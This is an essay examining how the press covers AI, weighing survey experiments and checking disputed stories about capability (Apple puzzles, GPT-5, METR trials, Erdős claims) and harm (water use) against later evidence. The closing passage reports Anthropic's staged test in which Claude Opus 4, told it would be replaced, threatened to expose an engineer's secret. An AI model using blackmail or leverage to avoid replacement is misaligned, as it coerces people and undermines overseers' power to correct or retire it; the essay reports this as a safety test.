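Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether sentences in which a chatbot "thinks" or "decides" mislead readers, as critics of the press assume. They assembled packets of seven or eight pages from published articles about language models or recommendation systems, the software that recommends videos and products to people. They edited each packet into two versions. Where one said nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", the other said nobody understands the mechanisms behind them.

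Hou and colleagues recruited Americans online and kept the 815 who correctly answered at least seven of nine comprehension questions about what they had read. Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether people will lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, whether safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society.

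Whether the wording was human-like or plain made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. When they combined the results for the two technologies, 12 of the 13 measures favored the hypothesis that both wordings have the same effect. The other measure, on whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive. It showed weak evidence of an effect among people who read about language models, but one weak result in 13 could easily be chance.

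A fifth group of 97 people read real articles about catastrophic dangers from AI, including a warning that its abilities "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". Afterwards, they had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factor for the first change was about 147,000, which is overwhelming evidence that opinions moved but doesn't measure how far. These readers had no comparison group, so some may have changed their answers because they guessed what the researchers were looking for. Still, an article's claims about AI probably matter much more than whether its verbs make a program sound human.

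### Beliefs about what AI can do

Most of these questions concern attitudes, such as whether AI is good or safe. Testing whether newspapers misinform people about AI's abilities requires questions about those abilities, and Hou and colleagues asked whether AI would be as good as human doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years. Among people who read the catastrophe articles, the answers to these questions alone were inconclusive. A combined score, which also covered whether AI would replace experts and whether people would prefer it to a human, fitted "no change" seven times better than "change". The articles made people gloomier about AI but did not clearly persuade them that it was better at human jobs.

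Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Participants saw either no headlines or five headlines with their opening lines. Depending on the group, the headlines were about AI wiping out or endangering humanity, about present harms such as bias, or about benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the style stayed constant. Participants then rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes.

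Hoes and Gilardi found that catastrophe headlines raised belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in their first experiment and 0.25 in their third. On a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31, which was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple hypothesis tests. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which remained higher than concern about catastrophe. This counts against the common objection that alarming coverage distracts people from problems AI is already causing.

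These scales differ, so the table gives each gap as a share of the whole scale.

| Experiment | Belief | Groups compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brodeur and colleagues | AI helps or harms the environment | Positive and negative text | 25% |
| Brodeur and colleagues | AI helps or harms the environment | Negative text and none | 15% |
| Hoes and Gilardi | AI could cause a catastrophe | Catastrophe headlines and none | 3% to 7% |
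| Brauner and colleagues | Factory robots are safe | Positive and negative article | 6% |
| Brauner and colleagues | Factory robots are valuable | Positive and negative article | 3% |

The shifts are largest when the question is about the same subject as the text and people had no firm opinion beforehand. A short article can probably mislead readers about a specific matter, such as how much electricity data centers use, more easily than it can change their overall opinion of AI.

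Neither Hoes and Gilardi nor Hou and colleagues tested the kind of article Kelsey Piper objects to, which assures readers that chatbots understand nothing. Researchers could test her complaint by giving some people such an article, asking everyone to predict which tasks a current chatbot will complete, and then running the chatbot on those tasks. This would show whether the article made people's predictions less accurate, which measuring attitudes can't show. Research on the public rarely addresses such questions. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI, of which about 12% used survey experiments. They were surprised to find almost nothing on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most tasks.

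### One article and years of news

A survey experiment can show that a text caused a change and can compare one text with another, but it is much worse at showing how regular exposure to news shapes opinion over several years.

In some ways these experiments exaggerate how much an article changes readers' opinions. Participants read to the end because researchers pay them and may test them, while more than 98% of the people who saw an average Upworthy headline never opened the story. Researchers also usually ask for opinions right after the reading, before participants have had time to forget the article or argue about it with a colleague. Finally, researchers choose what each participant reads. In ordinary life, people who dislike AI are more likely to open a hostile story, and it may not change their opinions much because they already agree with it.

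These experiments may also understate the effect of press coverage. Nobody in a 2026 experiment is new to the subject, and the people who read plain wording in Hou and colleagues' packets had probably seen chatbots described as "thinking" many times before. The experiment measured the effect of a few more pages. If years of headlines had already shaped everyone's views, the two groups would look alike even though coverage had a large effect. Hou and colleagues and Brauner and colleagues both note that they did not test repeated exposure.

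Multiplying the effect of one article by the number of articles a person reads doesn't give a realistic total either. If each negative article lowered a reader's opinion of factory robots by three points and the effect never faded, someone who started at 57 out of 100 and read one article a week would reach zero in about four months. Real opinions don't fall like that, because people forget, read favorable stories too, and sometimes use the technology themselves. How much of the effect remains after a year depends on how quickly the effect of each article fades, which a single survey can't measure.

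Researchers could learn more by giving the same people several articles over a few months and asking for their views well after the last one. They can also follow people who choose their own news, as a Dutch panel study of ChatGPT coverage did. This is closer to how people ordinarily read news, but without random assignment it is harder to tell whether the news changed people's views or their views led them to choose that news.

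## Checking stories about capability against the record

An article that changes readers' minds does no harm if it is right. Stories about what an AI system can do are among the easiest to check, because later tests often settle whether the claims were true. Five disputes from 2025 and 2026 are now old enough to compare with what happened next. Four began with people doubting AI and one with a company boasting.

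These cases are famous because people disputed them, so they can't give an error rate for the press. Estimating one would require checking a random sample of stories about capability. The list may also exaggerate how sceptical journalists were. The technology critic Max Read argued in CJR's *Q&A* (2025) that the most prominent technology columnists at the biggest American papers were "unquestionably non-skeptics". His examples came from The New York Times, where Ezra Klein had written that people in AI labs and government expected AI to match humans at any cognitive task within two or three years, a forecast it is still too early to check.

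### "Only predicting the next word"

In an opinion essay in The Atlantic's culture section on June 6, 2025, Tyler Austin Harper described language models as "impressive probability gadgets" that write by guessing which word is likely to follow another, not by thinking. The blogger jsr6720 quoted that sentence in *AI and the man behind the curtain*, admitting it was an oversimplification but thinking it still got at "the heart of the matter".

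A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. In pre-training, the first stage of training, developers adjust the model until its probabilities fit a very large collection of text, much of it from the internet. Harper's description suits a model at that stage.

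Kelsey Piper, writing in The Argument in 2026, installed GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on her laptop to show how a model behaves when it has only been trained to predict the next word. When she typed "who was the president in 1880", it continued the sentence with invented history about a president who had resigned and was then elected to Congress. Chatbots answer such questions because developers train them further to follow instructions, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the kinds of answers the developers want. Piper added that a chatbot will also write deliberately improbable sentences if asked, which would be strange if it could only produce the most likely word.

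Her demonstration is a little unfair. GPT-2 is a tiny model, as she said, and much larger models that have only been pre-trained can answer many questions if the prompt begins with a few examples. A reader commented on her article that every language model is a next-token predictor at every stage. He argued that later training only shifts the predictions and that almost all the information comes from pre-training.

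The reader is right that ChatGPT still produces its answers one token at a time. But after the later training, the probabilities also reflect what the developers rewarded, so they no longer estimate what would come next in any existing text. "Predicting the next word" then means little more than "writing one word after another", which people do too. The phrase doesn't indicate how hard a problem the system can solve.

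Scott Alexander accepts more of the reader's objection but rejects its conclusion. In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, he argues that people confuse what a system learned from with what it does inside. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person solving a math problem isn't thinking about reproduction. Many neuroscientists also think brains learn largely by predicting what they will sense next. Alexander's best evidence comes from researchers at Anthropic, who examined how its model Claude decides where to break a line of text. They found that the model represents its position in the line as a point on a curved shape in a six-dimensional space, and in effect rotates that shape to compare the position with the line's length. The model learned this method through training on prediction, but the method doesn't work by looking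 up which word usually follows another.

His argument shows that "it doesn't think" doesn't follow from "it learned by predicting words". It doesn't establish that chatbots do think, and he allows that some differences between brains and AI may be important. Newport, in *When it Comes to AI*, takes a position in between, agreeing that language models can hold an impressive amount of understanding but stressing that a finished model is a fixed network that doesn't learn, want anything or plan. That is a fair correction to people who talk about chatbots as if they were growing children. It is less helpful for judging AI agents, where other software runs the model repeatedly and feeds the results back to it. Piper described an agent that read a screenshot of a game's error message, worked out what had gone wrong in the code and fixed it while she did her job.

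Sceptics can call language models "stochastic parrots" and still accept that they are useful. The phrase comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. Cognitive Resonance's *In defense of stochastic parrots* calls it a nearly perfect metaphor, because the models work by statistics and have no conscious creature inside them. The essay also grants that the models are plainly useful to millions of people and warns other sceptics not to deny it. It opposes using them in schools because that usefulness lets students avoid the effort that learning requires.

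Harper's essay is therefore hard to mark true or false. The sentence about guessing words is defensible as a description of the output, and whether a chatbot "understands" depends mostly on what the word means. The conclusion readers were supposed to draw can be checked. According to Piper, Harper kept promoting the essay as an answer to the claim that AI would soon transform employment, and next-token prediction doesn't show whether that claim is true.

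### Highbrow misinformation

In *Highbrow climate misinformation*, the philosopher Heath, who coined the term Piper uses, calls such claims "highbrow" partly because educated people believe them and partly because of how they spread. The accurate claim often appears deep in the text, but the framing leads most readers to misunderstand it.

One of Heath's examples of "highbrow misinformation" is a Guardian headline that said just 100 companies were responsible for 71% of global emissions. Many readers would think of private corporations, but the list included states and state-owned producers, and investor-owned companies accounted for less than half of those emissions. Another is a newspaper column that said climate change would knock a third off the world economy. The study behind it compared the future economy with the larger one expected without further warming, and people would be richer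 than they are now in both cases. Persuasion's *How to Confront Highbrow Misinformation* uses Heath's phrase instead of Matthew Yglesias's similar term, "elite misinformation".

The term is useful when readers get a definite fact wrong, as they do about the 100 companies. It works less well for Harper's essay, because no measurement can show that readers are wrong about whether a chatbot thinks. Piper says the essay also contains plain errors, which would make it ordinary misinformation. People can also use the term as an insult for any accurate statement that supports a side they oppose. It fits best when a reporter gives a correct number but leaves out its limits, which happened more clearly in the coverage of two studies from the same summer.

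### Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. They used puzzles because they could increase the difficulty gradually and check every move by computer.

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023. In River Crossing, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

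The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell almost to zero beyond a certain size, around 8 disks for the Tower of Hanoi. Past that point they also wrote shorter reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the method for solving the puzzle didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the current approach might be facing "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

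News outlets quickly reported the Apple study in dramatic terms. Information Age ran the headline *Puzzles break advanced AI models, Apple research finds*, and Live Science called the study a "major blow" against Apple's competitors in *AI reasoning models aren't as smart as they were cracked up*. In *Apple Research Questions AI Reasoning Models Just Days Before WWDC* (2025), MacRumors wrote that the models relied on pattern matching "rather than genuine reasoning". Shojaee and colleagues had posed that as a question and acknowledged that their puzzles covered "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks". But they had also titled the paper "The Illusion of Thinking", which made the reporters' interpretation understandable.

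The most triumphant response was an opinion piece, *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, in which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus treated the results as confirmation of arguments he had been making about neural networks since 1998. He acknowledged that many people also make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi with 8 disks, but answered that computers exist to do tedious things reliably. The news stories would have been better if they had included his caveat about human mistakes.

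Objections appeared within days. Alex Lawsen wrote a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), largely with the AI model Claude Opus. He found that Apple's larger River Crossing puzzles, which had at least six pairs of people and a boat with three seats, had no solution, and that the models had scored zero for failing to find one. Lawsen also asked several models for a short computer program that would solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, though he ran too few trials to be sure of the success rate.

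His other main argument, that the Hanoi failures came from limits on how much text a model can produce, was weaker. By his own estimate of ten tokens per move, the models had room for 12 or 13 disks, but they were failing at 8. He then suggested that they were choosing to stop early, and quoted one model's output about stopping to avoid making the answer too long. He also corrected the first version of his reply, which had exaggerated how much text the task required.

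Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible puzzles and the longest Tower of Hanoi puzzles in a revised version, but defended their conclusion. With 8 disks, they wrote, a model typically made its first illegal move around move 40, long before it could have run out of space. In River Crossing, most models failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, an independent team (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) then repeated parts of the work with a different model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the results weakened both sides' arguments. The team let the model solve the Tower of Hanoi in short stages, so that the length of its answers could not be the problem, but it still began to fail at around 8 disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often looping through legal moves without finishing. In River Crossing,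 however, the model had little trouble with two-seat boats, which Apple had used for its three-pair puzzle, and it handled 100 pairs with a four-seat boat. It struggled mainly with four or five pairs and three seats, where very few sequences of moves work.

Part of the "collapse" comes from the scoring. One illegal move makes a whole solution wrong, so even a low error rate makes long solutions likely to fail. A model that got every move right 99% of the time would finish 5 disks in about 73% of attempts, 8 disks in 8%, and 10 disks almost never. Its score would drop sharply even though its skill at each move stayed the same. A steady error rate doesn't explain everything, though, because one model got past 100 moves with 10 disks but failed before the 50th with 12.

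By the summer of 2025, the evidence showed that reasoning models could not reliably carry out long procedures by hand, but it did not show that their reasoning was an illusion. Judged by the paper's own evidence, MacRumors' summary was a distortion. The River Crossing error, however, was Apple's, and most reporters writing on the day would have had no reason to suspect it, though they could have asked an outside researcher to read the paper before they told readers what it proved. The dispute is little evidence of whether today's models would still fail at 8 disks, since a limit on models from early 2025 may not apply to those of late 2026.

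### GPT-5 and the wall

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 after years of anticipation. New Scientist reported that its modest gains suggested AI progress was slowing, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was "hitting a wall". Cal Newport's New Yorker column, *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* (2025), ran under a summary that called GPT-5 the latest product to suggest that progress on language models "has stalled". Futurism's *Long Way to The Top* was a news story based on a quotation from Gary Marcus in that column, and it said the model had landed with "a wet thud".

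Newport summarized his argument on his website. GPT-3 and GPT-4 had improved so much, he wrote, because OpenAI made them larger and pre-trained them on more text. When that stopped producing such large gains, companies turned to post-training, which refines an existing model for particular kinds of task. He compared pre-training to building a car and post-training to souping it up. He thought post-training could raise scores on specific tests but would not bring the large general leaps that chief executives were promising.

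Many people were also judging a confusing product. Willison (2025) quoted the business professor Ethan Mollick, who explained that "GPT-5" was several models, and that a user might get one of the best available or one of the worst, even within a single conversation. GPT-5 ranked first on one independent index at its highest setting, but below the older GPT-4.1 at its lowest. A reporter who tried the free version for an afternoon could honestly have found it disappointing.

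Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* objected that people were comparing GPT-5 with rivals only months old, but had compared GPT-4 with much older technology. New Scientist's reporter, when asked for his evidence, cited two tests. On a general knowledge test, GPT-3 scored 44%, GPT-4 86% and GPT-5 only a few points more. On a coding test, they scored 0%, 67% and 93%. Neither test could have shown another leap as large as the one to GPT-4, because GPT-4 had already scored too high. On a harder coding test, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% of the problems and GPT-5 65%.

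METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, provides a better comparison. It hires skilled professionals to complete more than a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. AI models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve relating each model's chance of success to the time people needed. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

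| Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 9 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5 minutes |
| Best model in March 2025 | about 1 hour |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Best public models in November 2026, on new and harder tasks | up to 27 hours |

Even the figures available when the stalling stories appeared show no slowdown on this measure. GPT-4's horizon was about 33 times GPT-3's, while GPT-5's was only 27 times GPT-4's, and Obsolete conceded that this implied "a relative slowdown". But GPT-4 came 34 months after GPT-3, and GPT-5 came only 29 months after GPT-4, so the horizon doubled about every 6.7 months before GPT-4 and every 6.1 months after it.

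Later measurements made those stories look worse. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger set of tasks, which raised GPT-5's estimate by 55% and lowered those for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks had become too easy to measure anything above 16 hours reliably, and it then built harder ones. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The tasks changed between the last two rows of the table, so the exact ratio between them means little, but no plausible correction would turn the increase into a stall.

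The number is easy to misread in the other direction. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon does not mean that the AI works for two hours, since it is usually much faster than people when it succeeds. Nor does it mean that the AI can do any two-hour job. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The professionals used for comparison were also new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day, and a computer could check the answers, so the tasks were tidier than most paid work.

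Newport was partly right about that. Companies did make their biggest gains in areas such as coding and mathematics, where software can check answers and reinforcement learning can reward the correct ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two tasks in METR's November update that called for judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but their judgment is still clearly behind their coding.

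*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the strongest case against reading too much into the charts. Naam used internal data from OpenAI and Google on the length of real research tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability. Projections based on METR's measure gave task lengths 33 times longer than OpenAI's data and 41 times longer than Google's. He criticizes the projections more than METR's own tests, and he still calls AI's real-world abilities impressive. A journalist who reported in 2026 that AI can do anything a programmer does in 27 hours would be about as wrong as those who reported that AI progress was stalling.

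In one case the reporting itself was at fault. The Financial Times quoted Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, saying it made sense that people would focus on AI's applications instead of more abstract ideas about general intelligence. Brundage told Obsolete that the paper had cut the rest of his comment, in which he said that these technologies were "still proceeding very rapidly". The paper then added to the article without noting the change in a correction. The shortened quote was misleading whatever happened to AI afterwards, because it made a source who thought progress was fast appear to support the story that it was slow.

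Obsolete also blamed the stalling story for real decisions, noting that President Trump let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China soon after GPT-5's release. The timing doesn't support this well, because Nvidia had announced in July, before GPT-5 came out, that the government would allow the sales. The episode is better evidence that officials found the story convenient. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, wrote two days after GPT-5's release that "the Doomer narratives were wrong".

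### The slower programmers

METR also produced the best-known evidence on the sceptics' side, the trial that Cade Metz cited when his interviewer brought up the time horizons. In the trial, published in July 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they had contributed to for about five years on average. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude models from early 2025. The developers took 19% longer with AI than without it. Beforehand, they expected AI to save them 24% of the time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

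Random assignment makes METR's trial much stronger evidence than asking programmers how productive they feel, and the gap between what the developers believed and what happened is probably its most interesting result. But the trial had only 16 developers, and its estimate was consistent with a slowdown of anywhere from 2% to 39%. The developers also knew their code extremely well, so they had less to learn from AI, and many had never used Cursor before. METR said explicitly that the trial did not show that AI fails to speed up most developers, or that it would not help the same people later.

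Reuters kept the main caveat in its headline that AI slowed down some experienced software developers. Other headlines said only that AI tools made developers slower. Even Obsolete, while attacking misleading coverage, wrote that AI tools "can actually hurt programmers' productivity" without saying which programmers METR had studied. This is the sort of thing Heath had in mind. The 19% figure was correct, but most people who saw it in a headline would have drawn a broader conclusion than the trial supported.

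The time horizons and the trial are also more consistent with each other than Metz's interview suggested. A time horizon compares AI with a skilled newcomer on a well-defined task, while the trial gave AI to people who had known a messy project for years, so AI could easily outperform the newcomer and still hinder the experts.

METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, but the result was hard to interpret because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. In its update of February 24, 2026, it reported that developers from the first trial were now about 18% faster with AI and newly recruited ones about 4% faster, though neither result was precise enough to rule out a slowdown. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. If AI helped most on those tasks, the trial understated the benefit. METR thought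 that developers were probably gaining more from AI than they had been a year earlier, but called its data weak evidence of how much. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) lists the update along with an attempt to estimate time savings from the logs of coding agents, a method that doesn't require anyone to give up AI.

The headlines from July 2025 were thus about right for the people METR had tested, using the tools of the time, but they went out of date within months. In November 2026, according to Newsroom America, METR estimated that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. That estimate doesn't measure how long a programmer needs for one task, and it can't show that the original result was wrong. But anyone who still cites the 19% as evidence about current tools is making a mistake that METR has tried to prevent.

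### Ten Erdős problems

Sometimes the scepticism was correct. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left hundreds of unsolved problems, and solving one still earns a mathematician some attention. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others.

GPT-5 hadn't solved any of the problems. Weil was relying on a website that lists Erdős's problems, run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a published solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in papers he had missed. Demis Hassabis, who runs the rival company Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. Weil deleted his post. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also promoted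 the results, acknowledged that the model had found only existing solutions, but said this was still useful because old papers often describe a problem in quite different words.

He had a point, since finding a forgotten proof can save a mathematician months. But OpenAI's staff had announced something else, and a reporter who repeated the post without calling Bloom would have misinformed readers. Technology sites including The Decoder reported the correction within days, which gave their readers good reason to be suspicious of the company's next mathematical announcement.

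The next big story was true. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart. He believed that the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than the number of points, but the model showed that it can grow faster than that. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

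The evidence that came with OpenAI's two announcements helped distinguish them, but the company's record did not, because it had made both, seven months apart. The October evidence was a social media post and a list of problem numbers, and the person best placed to check them said the claim was wrong. The May announcement came with a proof that mathematicians could read line by line without having to trust OpenAI.

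## Checking stories about harm against the record

Stories about harm can rarely be checked as thoroughly as OpenAI's Erdős proof, which mathematicians could go through line by line. These stories usually make two claims: that something bad happened, and that it happens often enough, or on a large enough scale, to worry about. Reporters tend to have decent evidence for the first claim, but only a number taken from another source, or no number at all, for the second. Evidence for the second claim was the weak point in four well-known cases from 2024 to 2026, though these cases, like the disputes about capability, were hand-picked and can't give an error rate.

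### A bottle of water per email

In September 2024 The Washington Post reported that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, consumed 519 milliliters of water, slightly more than an ordinary bottle holds, to write a 100-word email. The Post calculated that if 16 million Americans sent one such email a week for a year, they would use as much water as all of Rhode Island's households do in a day and a half.

Other outlets soon repeated the number. TechRepublic stated it as fact in a headline, *Sending One Email With ChatGPT is the Equivalent of Consuming One Bottle* (Crouse, 2024), and Fortune repeated both the bottle figure and the yearly total. Andy Masley, a former physics teacher who runs an effective altruism group in Washington, lists nine more outlets and organizations that used it, including the fact-checking site Snopes, in *I might have found the specific way*. He has spent much of the past year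 challenging claims about AI and water.

The number came from Shaolei Ren, an engineer at the University of California, Riverside. *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper he co-wrote, multiplied the energy a response takes by the water each unit of energy requires. Data centers evaporate water to cool their servers, and power plants consume water to make the electricity. For GPT-3, Li and colleagues assumed 0.004 kilowatt-hours per medium-length response. In Microsoft's average American data center, each kilowatt-hour needed 0.55 liters of water for cooling and 3.14 liters at the power plant. They raised the power plant figure by 17% to account for the building's other electricity use. That comes to about 17 milliliters per response, or 30 responses to a bottle. Only 2.2 of the 17 milliliters evaporated at the data center.

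For GPT-4, the Post used an energy estimate of 0.14 kilowatt-hours, 35 times as much. At the same water rates, without the 17%, that gives 0.14 × (0.55 + 3.14) = 0.517 liters, almost exactly the published number. So the increase from a thirtieth of a bottle to a whole one came from the energy estimate, and Ren never published how he arrived at it.

Ren said on a podcast that writing two emails with GPT-4 took enough energy to drive a Tesla for a mile, or about 137 watt-hours per email. Masley thinks Ren got this figure by taking the energy use of Llama-3-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and multiplying it by 26 because GPT-4 was rumored to have 1.8 trillion. But according to the same rumors, GPT-4 used only about 280 billion parameters for any one word, which would make the multiplier four. Including other errors he believes he found,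 Masley estimates that Ren's figure is 50 to 250 times too high. His reconstruction fits the numbers closely but is still a guess.

The estimate also fails simpler tests. GPT-4's servers drew about 10 kilowatts each, so 0.14 kilowatt-hours would mean one email occupied an entire server for 50 seconds, but such servers handle many requests at once and answer in a few seconds. The blog post *WaPo is very wrong on ChatGPT energy use* (hauntsaninja, 2025) compares the cost of the electricity with OpenAI's prices. A 100-word email written by GPT-4o cost a customer about a tenth of a cent, while 0.14 kilowatt-hours costs more than a cent at ordinary rates. GPT-4o was newer and cheaper than the model the Post described, and the blogger, who has worked at OpenAI since 2020, is hardly neutral, but anyone can repeat the calculation.

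Ren told Deseret News (2026) that nobody should use a two-year-old number to describe today's systems, and that it is never correct to say AI uses a fixed amount of water. He now puts an average chatbot response at about 15 milliliters, including water used at power plants. By his account, the bottle figure is out of date, but the checks on servers and prices suggest it was already far too high in 2024, which would make it a distortion on the evidence of the time. The Post's reporters rightly consulted a qualified specialist, but they could have asked him why the bottle figure was 30 times his previous one.

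### Five drops, and what Google left out

In August 2025 Google published a much smaller number. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the electricity that the company's own servers used to run its Gemini assistant, including idle machines and the building's overhead. The median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 milliliters of water, or about five drops.

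Ren objected that Google counted only the water that cools its data centers and left out the water used to generate their electricity, a point *Expert Assessment* (2025) also makes. PC Gamer put his objection in its headline, *They're just hiding the critical information*. At 3.14 liters per kilowatt-hour, generating 0.24 watt-hours uses another 0.75 milliliters, and at the 4.35 liters in a more recent American government-backed report, it uses 1.04. The total is then 1.0 to 1.3 milliliters, which is four or five times Google's figure but still about 400 to 500 times less than the bottle.

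| Source | What it measures | Cooling only | With power plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, 2024 | 100-word email, GPT-4 | about 77 mL | 519 mL |
| Li and colleagues | Medium-length response, GPT-3, American average | 2.2 mL | 17 mL |
| Elsworth and colleagues | Median Gemini text prompt, May 2025 | 0.26 mL | 1.0 to 1.3 mL |

The 77 milliliters and the last total are calculations from the published rates.

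Google's paper also made an unfair comparison. It described its figure of 0.26 milliliters as orders of magnitude below an earlier estimate of 50, the top of the range that Li and colleagues had given for GPT-3. Most of that estimate was water used at power plants, which Google had excluded from its own. The comparable figure was 2.2 milliliters, about eight times Google's. The "five drops" figure is also only for a typical text prompt. Elsworth and colleagues say they chose the median because a small share of prompts use far more energy, and they leave out the energy used to train the models.

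Leaving out the water used by power plants is defensible if everybody does it. Jonathan Koomey, who has studied data centers for more than 25 years, told WIRED (2025) that he is increasingly convinced this water shouldn't count, because people don't count it for other industries. Masley adds that roughly half of it is evaporation from lakes behind hydroelectric dams, which would happen anyway. But a reporter who compares Google's drops with the Post's bottle needs to explain that only the Post's figure includes power-plant water.

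### The town in Chile

In *Empire of AI* (2025), a bestselling history of OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao wrote that a data center Google had proposed in Cerrillos, near Santiago, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the town's population. After Masley questioned the figure, Hao (2025) investigated and published a correction. A Chilean government document had labeled the residents' water use in liters when the figures were in cubic meters, a unit a thousand times larger.

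Google's application allowed for up to 169 liters a second, or 5.33 billion liters a year. Residents used 5.10 billion liters in 2019, so the data center could have used about 1.05 times as much. If the original version were right, each of the town's 88,000 people would have used only 0.16 liters a day, less than a glass, for everything, including drinking and washing. Hao wrote that a check of this kind would have caught the mistake and took full responsibility.

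Hao kept the figure of 169 liters, although it was the most Google could draw, not a forecast. Masley, in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, estimated actual use at about 22% of the town's. Hao answered that nobody agrees on how much to discount a maximum, and that companies sometimes ask for more later, as Amazon did in Spain. "Could use" is accurate for a permit, though many readers will take it as a prediction.

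In her second correction, she changed "consume" to "use" where she had written that AI might "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. The figure was a projection of water withdrawn, which includes water that goes back to the river. Consumed water is gone from the area, mostly by evaporation. Li and colleagues, who made the projection, expected AI to withdraw 11 times as much water as it consumed.

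Even after the correction, the people of Cerrillos had reason to worry. Chile was nearing its fifteenth straight year of drought, and Google halted the project after a court told the company to reconsider the effects of climate change on the aquifer. Fengqi You, an energy researcher at Cornell, told WIRED that data centers' water use will be a big problem in places already short of water, though it is not a nationwide crisis in the United States.

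Per-prompt figures can hide the strain on local water supplies, and so can the comparisons the industry favors. A burger takes hundreds of gallons of water to produce, as WIRED and Deseret News point out, but Li and colleagues note that most of the water behind farm products is rain held in the soil, while data centers mostly draw on rivers, lakes and groundwater that towns also need. Yearly totals can mislead too, because a data center's demand on the hottest days can rise to between six and ten times its average. Danelski, writing for the University of California, describes a 2026 study of these peaks in which Ren and his colleagues estimated that American water systems would need $10 billion to $58 billion of new capacity within about four years to meet them. Ren has an interest in a problem he helped bring to public attention, but towns do have to build enough capacity for peak demand,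 whatever the yearly total.

The bottle story exaggerated the effect of one person's email, and some of the rebuttals understate the effect one building can have on a small town. Local stories that gave a particular facility's permit, water source and peak demand were the most likely to prove accurate.

### Staged blackmail

Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a 120-page report on its testing. In one test, the company placed the model in an invented firm and gave it access to invented emails. The emails showed that a newer system was about to replace the model and that the engineer responsible had a secret. In most runs, the model threatened to reveal the secret. Fortune (2025) opened its story by stating without qualification that the model "often resorts to blackmail". Two paragraphs later, it explained that the testers had left the model only two real options, accepting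 replacement or attempting blackmail.

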